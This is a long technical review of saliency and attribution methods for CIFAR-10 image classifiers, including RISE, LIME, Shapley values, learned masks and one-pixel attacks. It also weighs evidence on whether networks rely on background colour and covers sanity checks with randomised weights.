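Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many random parts of the image at once. A mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplying the image by the mask dims the pixels with low values. After $N$ random masks, the score of pixel $i$ is

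$$S_c(i) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(i)$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is simply the mean prediction when pixel $i$ stays visible.

Masking each pixel independently would allow $2^{1024}$ different masks on CIFAR-10, and the resulting speckle could disrupt the classifier. RISE therefore generates a coarse random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, an 8-by-8 grid could be enlarged to 36 by 36 and cropped at random to 32 by 32.

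In the max example, with each input visible half the time, $a$ and $b$ both score 1. A third input that the function ignores still scores 0.75, because the output is 1 whenever $a$ or $b$ is visible. Only the differences between RISE scores are informative, so a colour scale that starts at zero can make pixels that the model ignores look important.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They tested the method on ImageNet and two other sets of large photographs, not on CIFAR-10. When they scored maps on ImageNet by deleting or restoring pixels in order of importance, the method did better than sliding-window occlusion and LIME. Some maps were still noisy, because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

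### Fitting a simple model: LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, scores whole segments of an image:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of segments, run the classifier, and repeat many times.
3. Give each altered copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
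4. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are visible. Its coefficients are the segment scores.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists its visible segments as ones and its grey segments as zeros, and $\Omega$ limits how many segments the model may use.

In the max example, a linear model with a constant term gives $a$ and $b$ coefficients of 0.5 each when all four combinations have equal weight. If the copy with both inputs covered gets almost no weight, both coefficients fall to about zero, because the other three outputs are all 1. Whether LIME detects redundancy therefore depends on the weighting, which the user chooses.

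The segments also limit what the map can show. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) stresses that segmentation is crucial to the explanation, and notes that LIME uses the Quick-Shift algorithm by default. At 32 by 32 pixels, a pale wing and the cloud behind it could easily end up in one segment, and LIME could not score them separately. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the presence or absence of segments can't explain why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro". The same would apply to a CIFAR-10 network that responded to the overall tint of a photograph.

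### Shapley values

The order-averaging alternative to Integrated Gradients described earlier is called the Shapley value. In game theory, it divides a group's winnings among its members. For images, the members are pixels or blocks of pixels and the winnings are the classifier's output. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the pixels in set $S$ are visible, pixel $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

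where $N$ is the set of all $n$ pixels. This is equivalent to starting with every pixel covered, uncovering them in a random order and averaging the change that pixel $i$ causes.

In the max example, the inputs can be added in two orders. Adding $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and $b$ has the same value. The two values add up to the full change in output, as Integrated Gradients scores do. For min(a, b), each input again gets 0.5. Shapley values avoid both errors of single-input occlusion, but a map of them can't show whether the network needed both wings or either one was enough.

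Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network on every possible set of visible pixels, which is $2^{1024}$ runs for a CIFAR-10 photograph. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces this number by considering only sets of nearby pixels. If each neighbourhood contains only a pixel and the four it shares an edge with, 32 runs per pixel are enough, or at most 32,768 for the whole photograph. The approximation is good if distant pixels interact weakly, which would not be true of a network that combines a nose at one end of the photograph with a tail at the other.

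*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that LIME's linear fit gives Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in one particular way, a method it calls Kernel SHAP. Other researchers train a second network to predict the values directly. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) does this for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, grouping the 1,024 pixels into 256 two-by-two blocks. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) builds the values into the classifier. On CIFAR-10, its networks gave more accurate Shapley values than a separate explainer network trained on the same classifiers.

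### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over many masks, a program can search for one good mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that destroys a class score:

$$m^* = \underset{m \in [0,1]^{\Lambda}}{\arg\min}\;\lambda\|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The mask $m$ has one value per pixel in the image grid $\Lambda$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. $\Phi$ replaces the deleted pixels with a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy. The first term penalises the deleted area and the second is the remaining class score. The search follows the gradient of their sum with respect to the mask, so unlike RISE it needs the network's derivatives. A variant searches for the smallest region that preserves the score. In the max example, with a small $\lambda$, the deletion mask removes both inputs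 but the preservation mask keeps only one, chosen arbitrarily.

Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search for a mask exploits quirks of the network. In one ImageNet photograph, the mask contained sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. They countered this by learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting the image slightly during the search. For a "chocolate sauce" photograph, the resulting mask unexpectedly covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce.

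The result depends on how the user balances the penalties. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the class score, mask area and smoothness are measured in different units, so different settings give masks that are hard to compare. They instead fix the area and search for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest class score. In one ImageNet example, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than keeping all of it.

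SEAMS, a current method from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), also looks for pixels that are sufficient to preserve an output. Unlike the search for sufficient input subsets, which selects whole pixels and stops at a confidence threshold, it learns a continuous mask $M$. The method builds a composite image

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + M'' \odot x_{\text{dist}} + N \odot x_{\text{blur}}$$

from the original $x$, a heavily distorted copy $x_{\text{dist}}$ and a blurred copy $x_{\text{blur}}$. At every pixel the three weights add up to 1. The search then minimises

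$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\bigr\|^2 + \lambda_\alpha \alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, $A$ applies random crops, rotations and colour changes, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original may stay visible.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on ImageNet and on retinal photographs, not on CIFAR-10. When they kept the top 10% of pixels in ImageNet images and estimated the rest from neighbouring values, a ViT-B/16 gave the target class an average probability of 74.2%, against 56.4% for the best competing method. Masks for a smaller vision transformer and a convolutional network had correlations of only about 0.3. Repeated searches on the same network gave correlations above 0.8, so random variation in the search does not explain the difference.

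A SEAMS mask is sufficient only in combination with its replacement pixels. Blurred sky is still blue, so a network that relied on the sky might still output "airplane" even if the mask left the sky out. The distorted copy, which also changes colours, reduces this risk but may not remove it. The method is also slow. It took about 49 seconds per image in the main benchmark, so 10,000 photographs would take almost six days.

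### Changing one pixel to mislead the network

A pixel can also change a prediction without having supported the original answer. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for a change to a single pixel that would make a CIFAR-10 classifier give the wrong class. Each candidate change is a position and a new red, green and blue value. In the main setup, the search starts with 400 random candidates and combines them into 400 new ones in each round, for up to 100 rounds. A new candidate replaces its parent if it misleads the classifier more. The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities.

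Su and colleagues ran the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs and on a version from the competition site Kaggle:

| Network | Original test set | Kaggle version | Kaggle version, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.60% | 68.71% | 49.70% |
| Network in Network | 35.20% | 72.85% | 41.72% |
| VGG-16 | 31.40% | 63.53% | 15.57% |

The Kaggle rates are higher partly because that version contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered photographs, and partly because Su and colleagues included images that the networks already misclassified. On the original set, they attacked 500 correctly classified photographs per network. The networks in the Kaggle experiment were only 85% to 88% accurate, so the rates may not apply to current models.

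A one-pixel attack changes a pixel to the most damaging colour it can find, whereas occlusion tries to remove the pixel's information. There are about 17 billion ways to recolour one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and single-pixel occlusion with a fixed fill tries 1,024 of them, one for each pixel. A successful attack shows that the network reacts strongly to a new dot at that position, even though the original pixel might have been plain sky.

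A follow-up experiment supports this reading. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) took successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and made the same change at a different pixel. The attack still worked 31.3% of the time at an adjacent pixel, but only 3.1% of the time at a random one. The vulnerability therefore extends over a small area around the original pixel, as one would expect from filters that cover several pixels at once.

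### Are covered images a fair test?

Greying out a pixel in a blue sky also adds a grey dot, so an occlusion map may partly record how the network reacts to the fill. This is the main objection to all the methods in this section. The network never saw photographs with grey squares in training, so its output for them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region left visible on a plain background, which a classifier may call a balloon because of its shape.

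Blurring avoids most of the sharp edges but barely changes a blue sky, as with a blurred baseline. Estimating missing pixels from their neighbours, as Trędowicz and colleagues did to test SEAMS, has a similar weakness when the gap is small, because the neighbours of a sky pixel are also blue. A generative model can produce a more realistic fill, but if most of the airplane is visible, it may redraw the missing wing. The network's output would then barely change, even if the network had used the wing.

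Another approach is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to handle masked images. *FastSHAP* (2021) compares this with filling the masked pixels with zeros. Masked images resemble the surrogate's training data, but the resulting map explains the surrogate, which may use different pixels from the original classifier.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, argue that a fill can look odd without misleading the network, so appearance is a poor test. They measure how much of the interaction between pixels survives masking and how much new interaction the fill creates. Lower values are better:

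| Fill | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values conditioned on the visible pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The dataset mean is the second-best fill on digits and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a fill that works on one dataset may not suit another. The learned values' low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the values come from Ren and colleagues' own method, which is based on the same theory as the measure.

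A small example from the same paper shows how much the fill can matter. Let $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$, with $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$. Fill values of 2 for $x_p$ and 3 for $x_q$ make the product zero, and each input gets a Shapley value of $0.5w$. If both fill values are 1, the Shapley values become $-w$ and 0. The function and the input are the same, but for positive $w$, $x_p$ now appears to lower the output and $x_q$ appears irrelevant.

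Repeating the test with several fills helps check whether the result depends on the fill. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks using blur, simplified them and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs using blur, noise and a constant colour as fills. Class scores fell quickly with all three, which makes it less likely that the masks worked only because of a quirk of blurring.

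## Sky, water and grass: testing the role of background colour

When the map of an airplane photograph is bright over the sky, people often conclude that the network recognises airplanes by blue, and they draw the same conclusion about ships and water. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (2023) describes classifiers' use of water or sky to label boats or planes as a known shortcut. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) says that a network relies on water to classify waterbirds, and illustrates this with a Grad-CAM map of a land bird in front of water that the network misclassified as a waterbird.

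The map is not enough to support the conclusion about blue, because one photograph does not represent a class and a region can matter for reasons other than its colour.

### Class-averaged maps

There seems to be no well-known set of class-averaged maps for CIFAR-10, though a claim about airplanes in general might appear to need such a map. Published maps usually cover single photographs. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), for example, trained a second network to make masks for a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92% accurate, and shows the results for randomly selected images. People could easily recognise the objects after masking, which the paper takes as confirmation that the classifier had learned the classes correctly, but their recognition only shows that the masks are plausible.

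Class averages have been computed for object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) rescaled the maps within each category to a common size and averaged them, for every category in MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs. For some categories the average was fairly high outside the boxes, which the paper interprets as use of the surroundings. CIFAR-10 has no boxes for lining up the objects. The paper also mentions clustering the maps of a class instead of averaging them. This could separate airplane photographs in which a network used the sky from those in which it used the wings.

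A linear classifier avoids the averaging problem because its logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values. The input gradient is therefore the same for every photograph, and the class average equals the weights. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of Stanford course notes, suggests that a linear "ship" classifier would probably have many positive weights for blue and negative ones for red and green. A map that kept the signs and showed the three colours separately would show this directly. In a convolutional network, the gradient varies between photographs, so its average has no such exact meaning.

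### Why a map cannot identify colour

Even a correct map shows where the important pixels are without showing which property of them matters. Take a classifier whose airplane logit is the mean blue value minus the mean red value:

$$z = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{i=1}^{1024}(B_i - R_i)$$

This classifier uses only colour, and its gradient at every pixel is +1/1024 for blue, 0 for green and −1/1024 for red. Summing the gradient over the three channels, as *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* does to draw its CIFAR-10 maps, gives zero everywhere, so the map is blank for every photograph. Taking the largest absolute value, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* does, gives 1/1024 at every pixel, so the map is uniform.

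Gradient times input is better at identifying the sky. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, a sky pixel has red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.6, 0.9), and a fuselage pixel is dark grey, with values of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The sky pixel scores 0.5/1024 and the fuselage pixel scores 0.

But a classifier that ignores hue can produce nearly the same map. If its logit is the average brightness of the photograph, the sky pixel scores 0.63/1024 and the fuselage pixel 0.1/1024, so both classifiers' maps show a bright sky and a dark airplane. Converting the photograph to grey while keeping each pixel's average brightness distinguishes the two classifiers, because the blue-minus-red logit falls to zero and the brightness logit stays the same.

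A real network could also respond to the smoothness of the sky or to a horizon, so testing the claim about blue requires changing the colours, or at least comparing photographs with different background colours.

### Shifting every hue

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, changed the colours of whole photographs. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and shifted the hues of the test images by amounts from −180° to 180°. A shift of 120° in one direction turns the sky pixel above into (0.9, 0.4, 0.6), which is pink, while grey pixels stay grey. Lengyel and colleagues also trained a network with colour jitter, meaning random colour changes during training:

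| Training | Original test set | Average over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.69% | 85.26% |
| With colour jitter | 93.03% | 92.91% |

Hue shifts lower the ordinary network's accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points, so it uses hue. The average includes small shifts, so large ones probably lower accuracy more. But the network trained with colour jitter is almost as accurate on the original photographs, though its accuracy barely depends on hue. Hue therefore helps an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but is not essential for the task. On Flowers-102, a dataset of flower species, the same kind of test lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 66.79% to 13.41%.

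These figures cover all ten classes together, and the shift changes the colour of the object as well as the background. A green frog, for example, turns purple along with the leaf it sits on. So the test can't show whether the network relies on the blue of the sky.

### CIFAR-10-B: accuracy by background colour

In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) labelled every CIFAR-10 test photograph by its background colour, meaning the colour that covers the largest area around the object. If two colours cover about the same area, the label is the one that appears farther away. The label "Others" includes photographs with no dominant background colour and those that the object almost fills. One person assigned the labels, and two others checked 500 of them. The checkers agreed with 91.8% of those 500 at first and with another 5.4% after discussion.

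The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-B, contains these numbers of photographs:

| Class | Blue | Green | Brown | Grey | White | Black | Red | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 609 | 85 | 102 | 112 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Ship | 711 | 71 | 56 | 88 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Automobile | 147 | 177 | 230 | 262 | 130 | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Truck | 278 | 121 | 177 | 180 | 187 | 24 | 2 | 31 |
| Bird | 179 | 453 | 237 | 58 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 9 |
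| Cat | 137 | 171 | 299 | 130 | 57 | 84 | 63 | 59 |
| Deer | 99 | 604 | 227 | 27 | 8 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 124 | 271 | 297 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 58 | 40 |
| Frog | 75 | 417 | 238 | 64 | 56 | 49 | 15 | 86 |
| Horse | 108 | 493 | 251 | 29 | 41 | 50 | 7 | 21 |

The best classifier using only the colour label would always guess the most common class for each colour, such as ship for blue and deer for green. By these counts, it would correctly classify 2,296 of the 10,000 photographs, or 23%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Exact shades would carry more information than these eight labels, but a network with 95% accuracy must be using much more than the rough background colour.

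How useful blue is also depends on which classes are being compared. The same strategy would separate airplanes from horses with 81% accuracy, because most airplanes have blue backgrounds and most horses have green or brown ones. It would separate airplanes from ships with only 56% accuracy, barely better than chance. For Captum's airplane image, a network that used only blue could rule out many animals but not ships.

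Chiu and colleagues then trained an 18-layer ResNet, which reached 95.16% accuracy. For each class, they plotted overall accuracy beside accuracy on the worst background colour. They single out airplane, bird and deer as classes with large gaps between the two. The gap for birds remained when they trained with AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of image changes. Gaps also remained in a network pretrained on ImageNet.

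Accuracy on the worst background colour is an unreliable measure because some groups are tiny. Only four deer have a red background, so a single mistake lowers that group's accuracy to 75%. A network with 95% accuracy on every background would have about a 19% chance of making at least one mistake on four photographs.

Chiu and colleagues also use a measure that gives small groups less weight. For class $c$, let $n_i$ be the number of photographs in colour group $i$, $s_i$ the accuracy for that group and $\bar{s}$ the accuracy for the class. Then

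$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{\sum_i n_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i n_i - 1}, \qquad \text{MacroStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\sigma_c^2}$$

A higher MacroStd means that accuracy varies more between background colours. The ordinary ResNet's value is 2.24 percentage points. Some variation would occur even if mistakes had nothing to do with colour. With $G$ groups, accuracy $p$ and $n$ photographs per class, chance alone gives $\sigma_c^2$ an expected value of about

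$$\frac{(G-1)\,p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

With eight groups, 95% accuracy and 1,000 photographs, chance alone would produce a spread in accuracy of about 1.8 points between groups. The measured spread is larger, so background colour probably matters, but much of the variation could be chance.

The chance level also falls as accuracy rises, which makes it harder to compare training methods. Chiu and colleagues propose FlowAug, which uses a generative model to alter the training images, including their colours. Its best variant has a MacroStd of 1.65 at 96.22% accuracy, close to the 1.6 or so that chance would produce at that accuracy, so there is little detectable dependence on background colour.

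Uneven accuracy doesn't prove that colour itself causes the mistakes. An airplane with a green background is probably on or near the ground, so it may also appear from an unusual angle or have vehicles beside it. Any of these could cause the network's mistakes.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), which uses a different design, supports the link for airplanes and horses. It trains a network on one part of a dataset, continues training on another part and records which of the earlier examples the network starts to get wrong. A 9-layer ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 horses and airplanes quickly forgot airplanes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones. The paper infers that the network relied on the background. But the background is more useful in this two-class task, where the colour label alone gives 81% accuracy, than in the full task.

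*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses all ten classes and finds that the CIFAR-10 test images least confusing to models usually have typical backgrounds. These images also tend to have typical textures and object features, so the background may not be what makes them easy to classify.

### CIFAR-10S: making colour predict the class

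Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, tested whether a network would use colour if the training data made it informative. In their version of the dataset, CIFAR-10S, five classes have 95% of their training photographs in colour and 5% in greyscale, and the other five have the reverse. Half of the 50,000 training photographs are therefore in colour, but whether a photograph is in colour is a strong clue to its class. The test set is used once entirely in colour and once entirely in greyscale, so the clue no longer helps.

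An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10S scored 89.0% on the colour test set and 88.0% on the greyscale one. When it misclassified colour photographs, it tended to choose one of the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour. A network trained only on greyscale photographs scored higher on the colour test set, at 93.0%.

A network can recognise most of the airplanes and ships in CIFAR-10 without colour. The greyscale network's 93.0% accuracy means it misclassified 700 of 10,000 photographs, so even if all 700 were airplanes or ships, it classified the other 1,300 photographs in those two classes correctly. The network may still use the background, since a grey sky can be brighter and smoother than grey grass.

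The experiment shows that networks can learn a colour shortcut even when the object alone would be enough to identify the class. With separate output layers for colour and greyscale photographs, the same architecture averaged 92.0% accuracy on the two test sets, compared with 88.5% for the ordinary version. The architecture could therefore learn better features from the same skewed data.

Wang and colleagues also found colour information in a network without this bias. They trained a network on ordinary colour photographs, then trained a simple linear classifier on its internal features to distinguish colour from greyscale images, which it did with 82% accuracy. This does not show that the network used colour information to predict classes, because its features can contain information that does not affect the prediction.

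CIFAR-10S also illustrates the problem with maps. The shortcut is whether the photograph is in colour, which has no particular location in the image. A map might highlight the object, the background or both, but none of these patterns would identify the shortcut.

### RIVAL10: adding noise to the background

Researchers need an object's outline to separate it from the background. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) hired workers to draw outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, except that "equine", which includes horses and zebras, replaces "horse". The photographs have a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10's and cover narrower categories. For example, all the ships are ocean liners or container ships.

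For a photograph $x$, let $m$ be 1 at the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and let $n$ be random noise with mean zero. Moayeri and colleagues made two noisy versions:

$$x_{\text{object}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad x_{\text{background}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - m))$$

"Clip" keeps the pixel values in the valid range. The experiment used seven noise strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0–255 scale, and ten random trials for each strength. With about 5,000 test photographs, this gives 350,000 trials per model.

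If $a_o$ is the accuracy with a noisy object, $a_b$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar{a}$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_b - a_o}{2\min(\bar{a}, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

Suppose a network scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. Its RFS is 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average accuracy, which lets us compare networks with different overall resistance to noise.

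On average, the models were more sensitive to the object than to the background. Of the groups tested, adversarially trained ResNets, whose training images are altered to mislead them, had the lowest RFS. The results also varied greatly by class. For ships, several models were often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise in the object. The paper is inconsistent about which other class shows this pattern, naming birds in two places and cats in another.

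Noise is a poor test of colour, though. Moderate noise with a mean of zero barely changes the average colour of a large area, so noisy water is still blue on average and the output of the blue-minus-red classifier would hardly change. The result for ships supports the claim that networks use the water or coast around a ship, but not the claim that they use the water's blue colour.

Moayeri and colleagues also replaced whole backgrounds with grey, which removes colour and all other background detail. Accuracy fell most for adversarially trained ResNets and for SimCLR, a network trained on unlabelled images. When the researchers trained a new final layer on the photographs with grey backgrounds, only the vision transformers classified them without a substantial loss of accuracy.

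They then compared the noise results with Grad-CAM maps. They marked every pixel that scored at least 0.5 and measured how well the marked area overlapped with the object's outline. The average overlap was similar for all the models, despite large differences in RFS. The maps of adversarially trained ResNets aligned closely with the object, although these models had the lowest RFS in the noise test. The maps alone would not have shown the effect of adversarial training.

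Overlap and sensitivity to noise are different measures, so the disagreement does not prove that the maps were wrong. The maps also helped Moayeri and colleagues find suspicious cases. Among photographs whose maps matched the object poorly, they found ships with highlighted water and birds with highlighted branches and bird feeders.

### Ten classes or a thousand

A network may need the object less when it has few classes to tell apart. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* with a network that learned from head-camera videos without labels. They froze its weights and trained two linear probes, single output layers that use the network's features. One probe learned the ten classes of STL-10, another set of photographs with classes such as airplane and car, and the other learned a thousand ImageNet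 classes.

Grad-CAM maps of the same STL-10 photographs highlighted grass and sky when the probe predicted ten classes, and object parts such as wheels and an airplane's wing when it predicted a thousand. Both probes used the same features from the frozen network, so the difference comes from the probes and the classes they predicted. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that STL-10 and CIFAR-10 have too few classes for evaluating how well a network represents objects.

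The explanation is reasonable, since sky leaves far fewer candidates among ten classes than among a thousand. But the evidence is Grad-CAM maps of example photographs from STL-10, so it has the same limits as other maps and does not directly concern CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, Schaumlöffel and colleagues cite Chiu and colleagues as finding that models reach high accuracy "by solely relying on background colors". But CIFAR-10-B shows uneven accuracy, and its colour labels alone would give only 23% accuracy, so it does not support that claim.

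The same study also tests networks without using maps, on ImageNet-9, which includes photographs with the background removed and others with the object replaced by more background. Accuracy on the second kind measures how much a network can infer from the background alone. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared networks trained on video crops of different sizes, centred on where the camera wearer was probably looking. Networks trained on medium-sized crops were more accurate than those trained on whole frames when the background was missing, and less accurate when the object was missing. The researchers report these scores relative to one another, so they show that training affects reliance on the background, but not how accurate a CIFAR-10 classifier would be using the background alone.

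### Which claims about classes have support

The evidence that CIFAR-10 networks use the background is strongest for airplanes. A ten-class network was less accurate on airplanes with some background colours, and a two-class network quickly forgot airplanes in front of green. Neither experiment separates the effect of colour from that of the rest of the scene. For birds and deer, the evidence comes from the uneven accuracies in CIFAR-10-B, some of which were measured on very small groups of images. For horses, it comes from the two-class network.

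The claim about ships is weaker than the count of 711 ship images with blue backgrounds might suggest. The best evidence that networks use a ship's surroundings comes from RIVAL10's larger photographs, and the noise added in that test left the water roughly blue. The hue experiment shows that colour matters on CIFAR-10, but it does not show for which classes or in which part of the photograph.

Background swapping could provide a more direct test. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, fills in the holes and combines each object with other backgrounds. It adds the new images to the training data to make classifiers rely less on the background. Researchers could use similar images to test a trained CIFAR-10 network. They could put an airplane in front of grass, then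 in front of its original sky tinted green. If only the grass lowered the airplane logit, the network would be responding to something other than blue. Because the images are 32 by 32 pixels, researchers would need to cut out the airplane carefully to avoid carrying over some of the old sky at its edges.

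## Object outlines: comparing maps from trained and randomised networks

If a map traces an airplane rather than the sky around it, the outline is evidence of what the network learned only if it depends on the training. People tend to conclude from such a map that the network has learned the shape of an airplane, but an edge detector traces the airplane too, without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on training by comparing those from ordinary networks with those from networks whose weights or training labels they had randomised.

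### Randomising weights and labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues start with a trained network and a photograph. They replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and make the map again. They then randomise the layer below as well, and continue down to the first layer. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained.

Captum's tutorial network has five layers with weights, so the top-down version would take five steps. The last layer holds less than 2% of the network's parameters, but it turns 84 internal numbers into the ten logits. Randomising it in the first step makes the airplane logit an arbitrary mixture of those 84 numbers, unrelated to airplanes. A map that explains the airplane logit should therefore change at that step.

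For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network has to memorise them, and its accuracy on test images is no better than chance. If maps from a CIFAR-10 network trained this way still outlined the airplanes in test photographs, the outlines could not show how a network recognises airplanes.

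The original experiments did not use CIFAR-10. Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 blocks, and on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The closest CIFAR-10 experiment covered here is in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which randomises the values that a method sends backwards through the network instead of the weights.

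### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by score. One keeps the signs of the scores and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches at the same position in both maps. The fourth uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

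For $n$ pixels without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The version with signs and the version without can give very different answers. Suppose a photograph has two bright wing pixels and two dark background pixels, and a researcher computes gradient times input before and after randomising the network:

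| Pixel | Value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, randomised | Product, trained | Product, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Wing 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Background 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Background 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

If signs are ignored, the two sets of gradients have a rank correlation of 0. The two sets of products have a correlation of 0.8, because the wing pixels rank highest in both maps and only the background pixels swap ranks. With signs included, the correlation of the products is 0.2. A viewer who saw only the sizes would see the same bright wing in both maps, although one of the two wing pixels has changed from evidence against the class to evidence for it.

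Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what a low similarity value looks like. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures. A clearly positive value therefore means something in the map survived the randomisation.

### Results by method

The methods fall into three groups:

| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
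|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs scramble | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. When they applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, the maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were practically indistinguishable.

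In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation without signs all reflected this, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly objected that Integrated Gradients passes the weight-randomisation test if the map keeps its signs. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people draw the maps, but people commonly draw them without signs.

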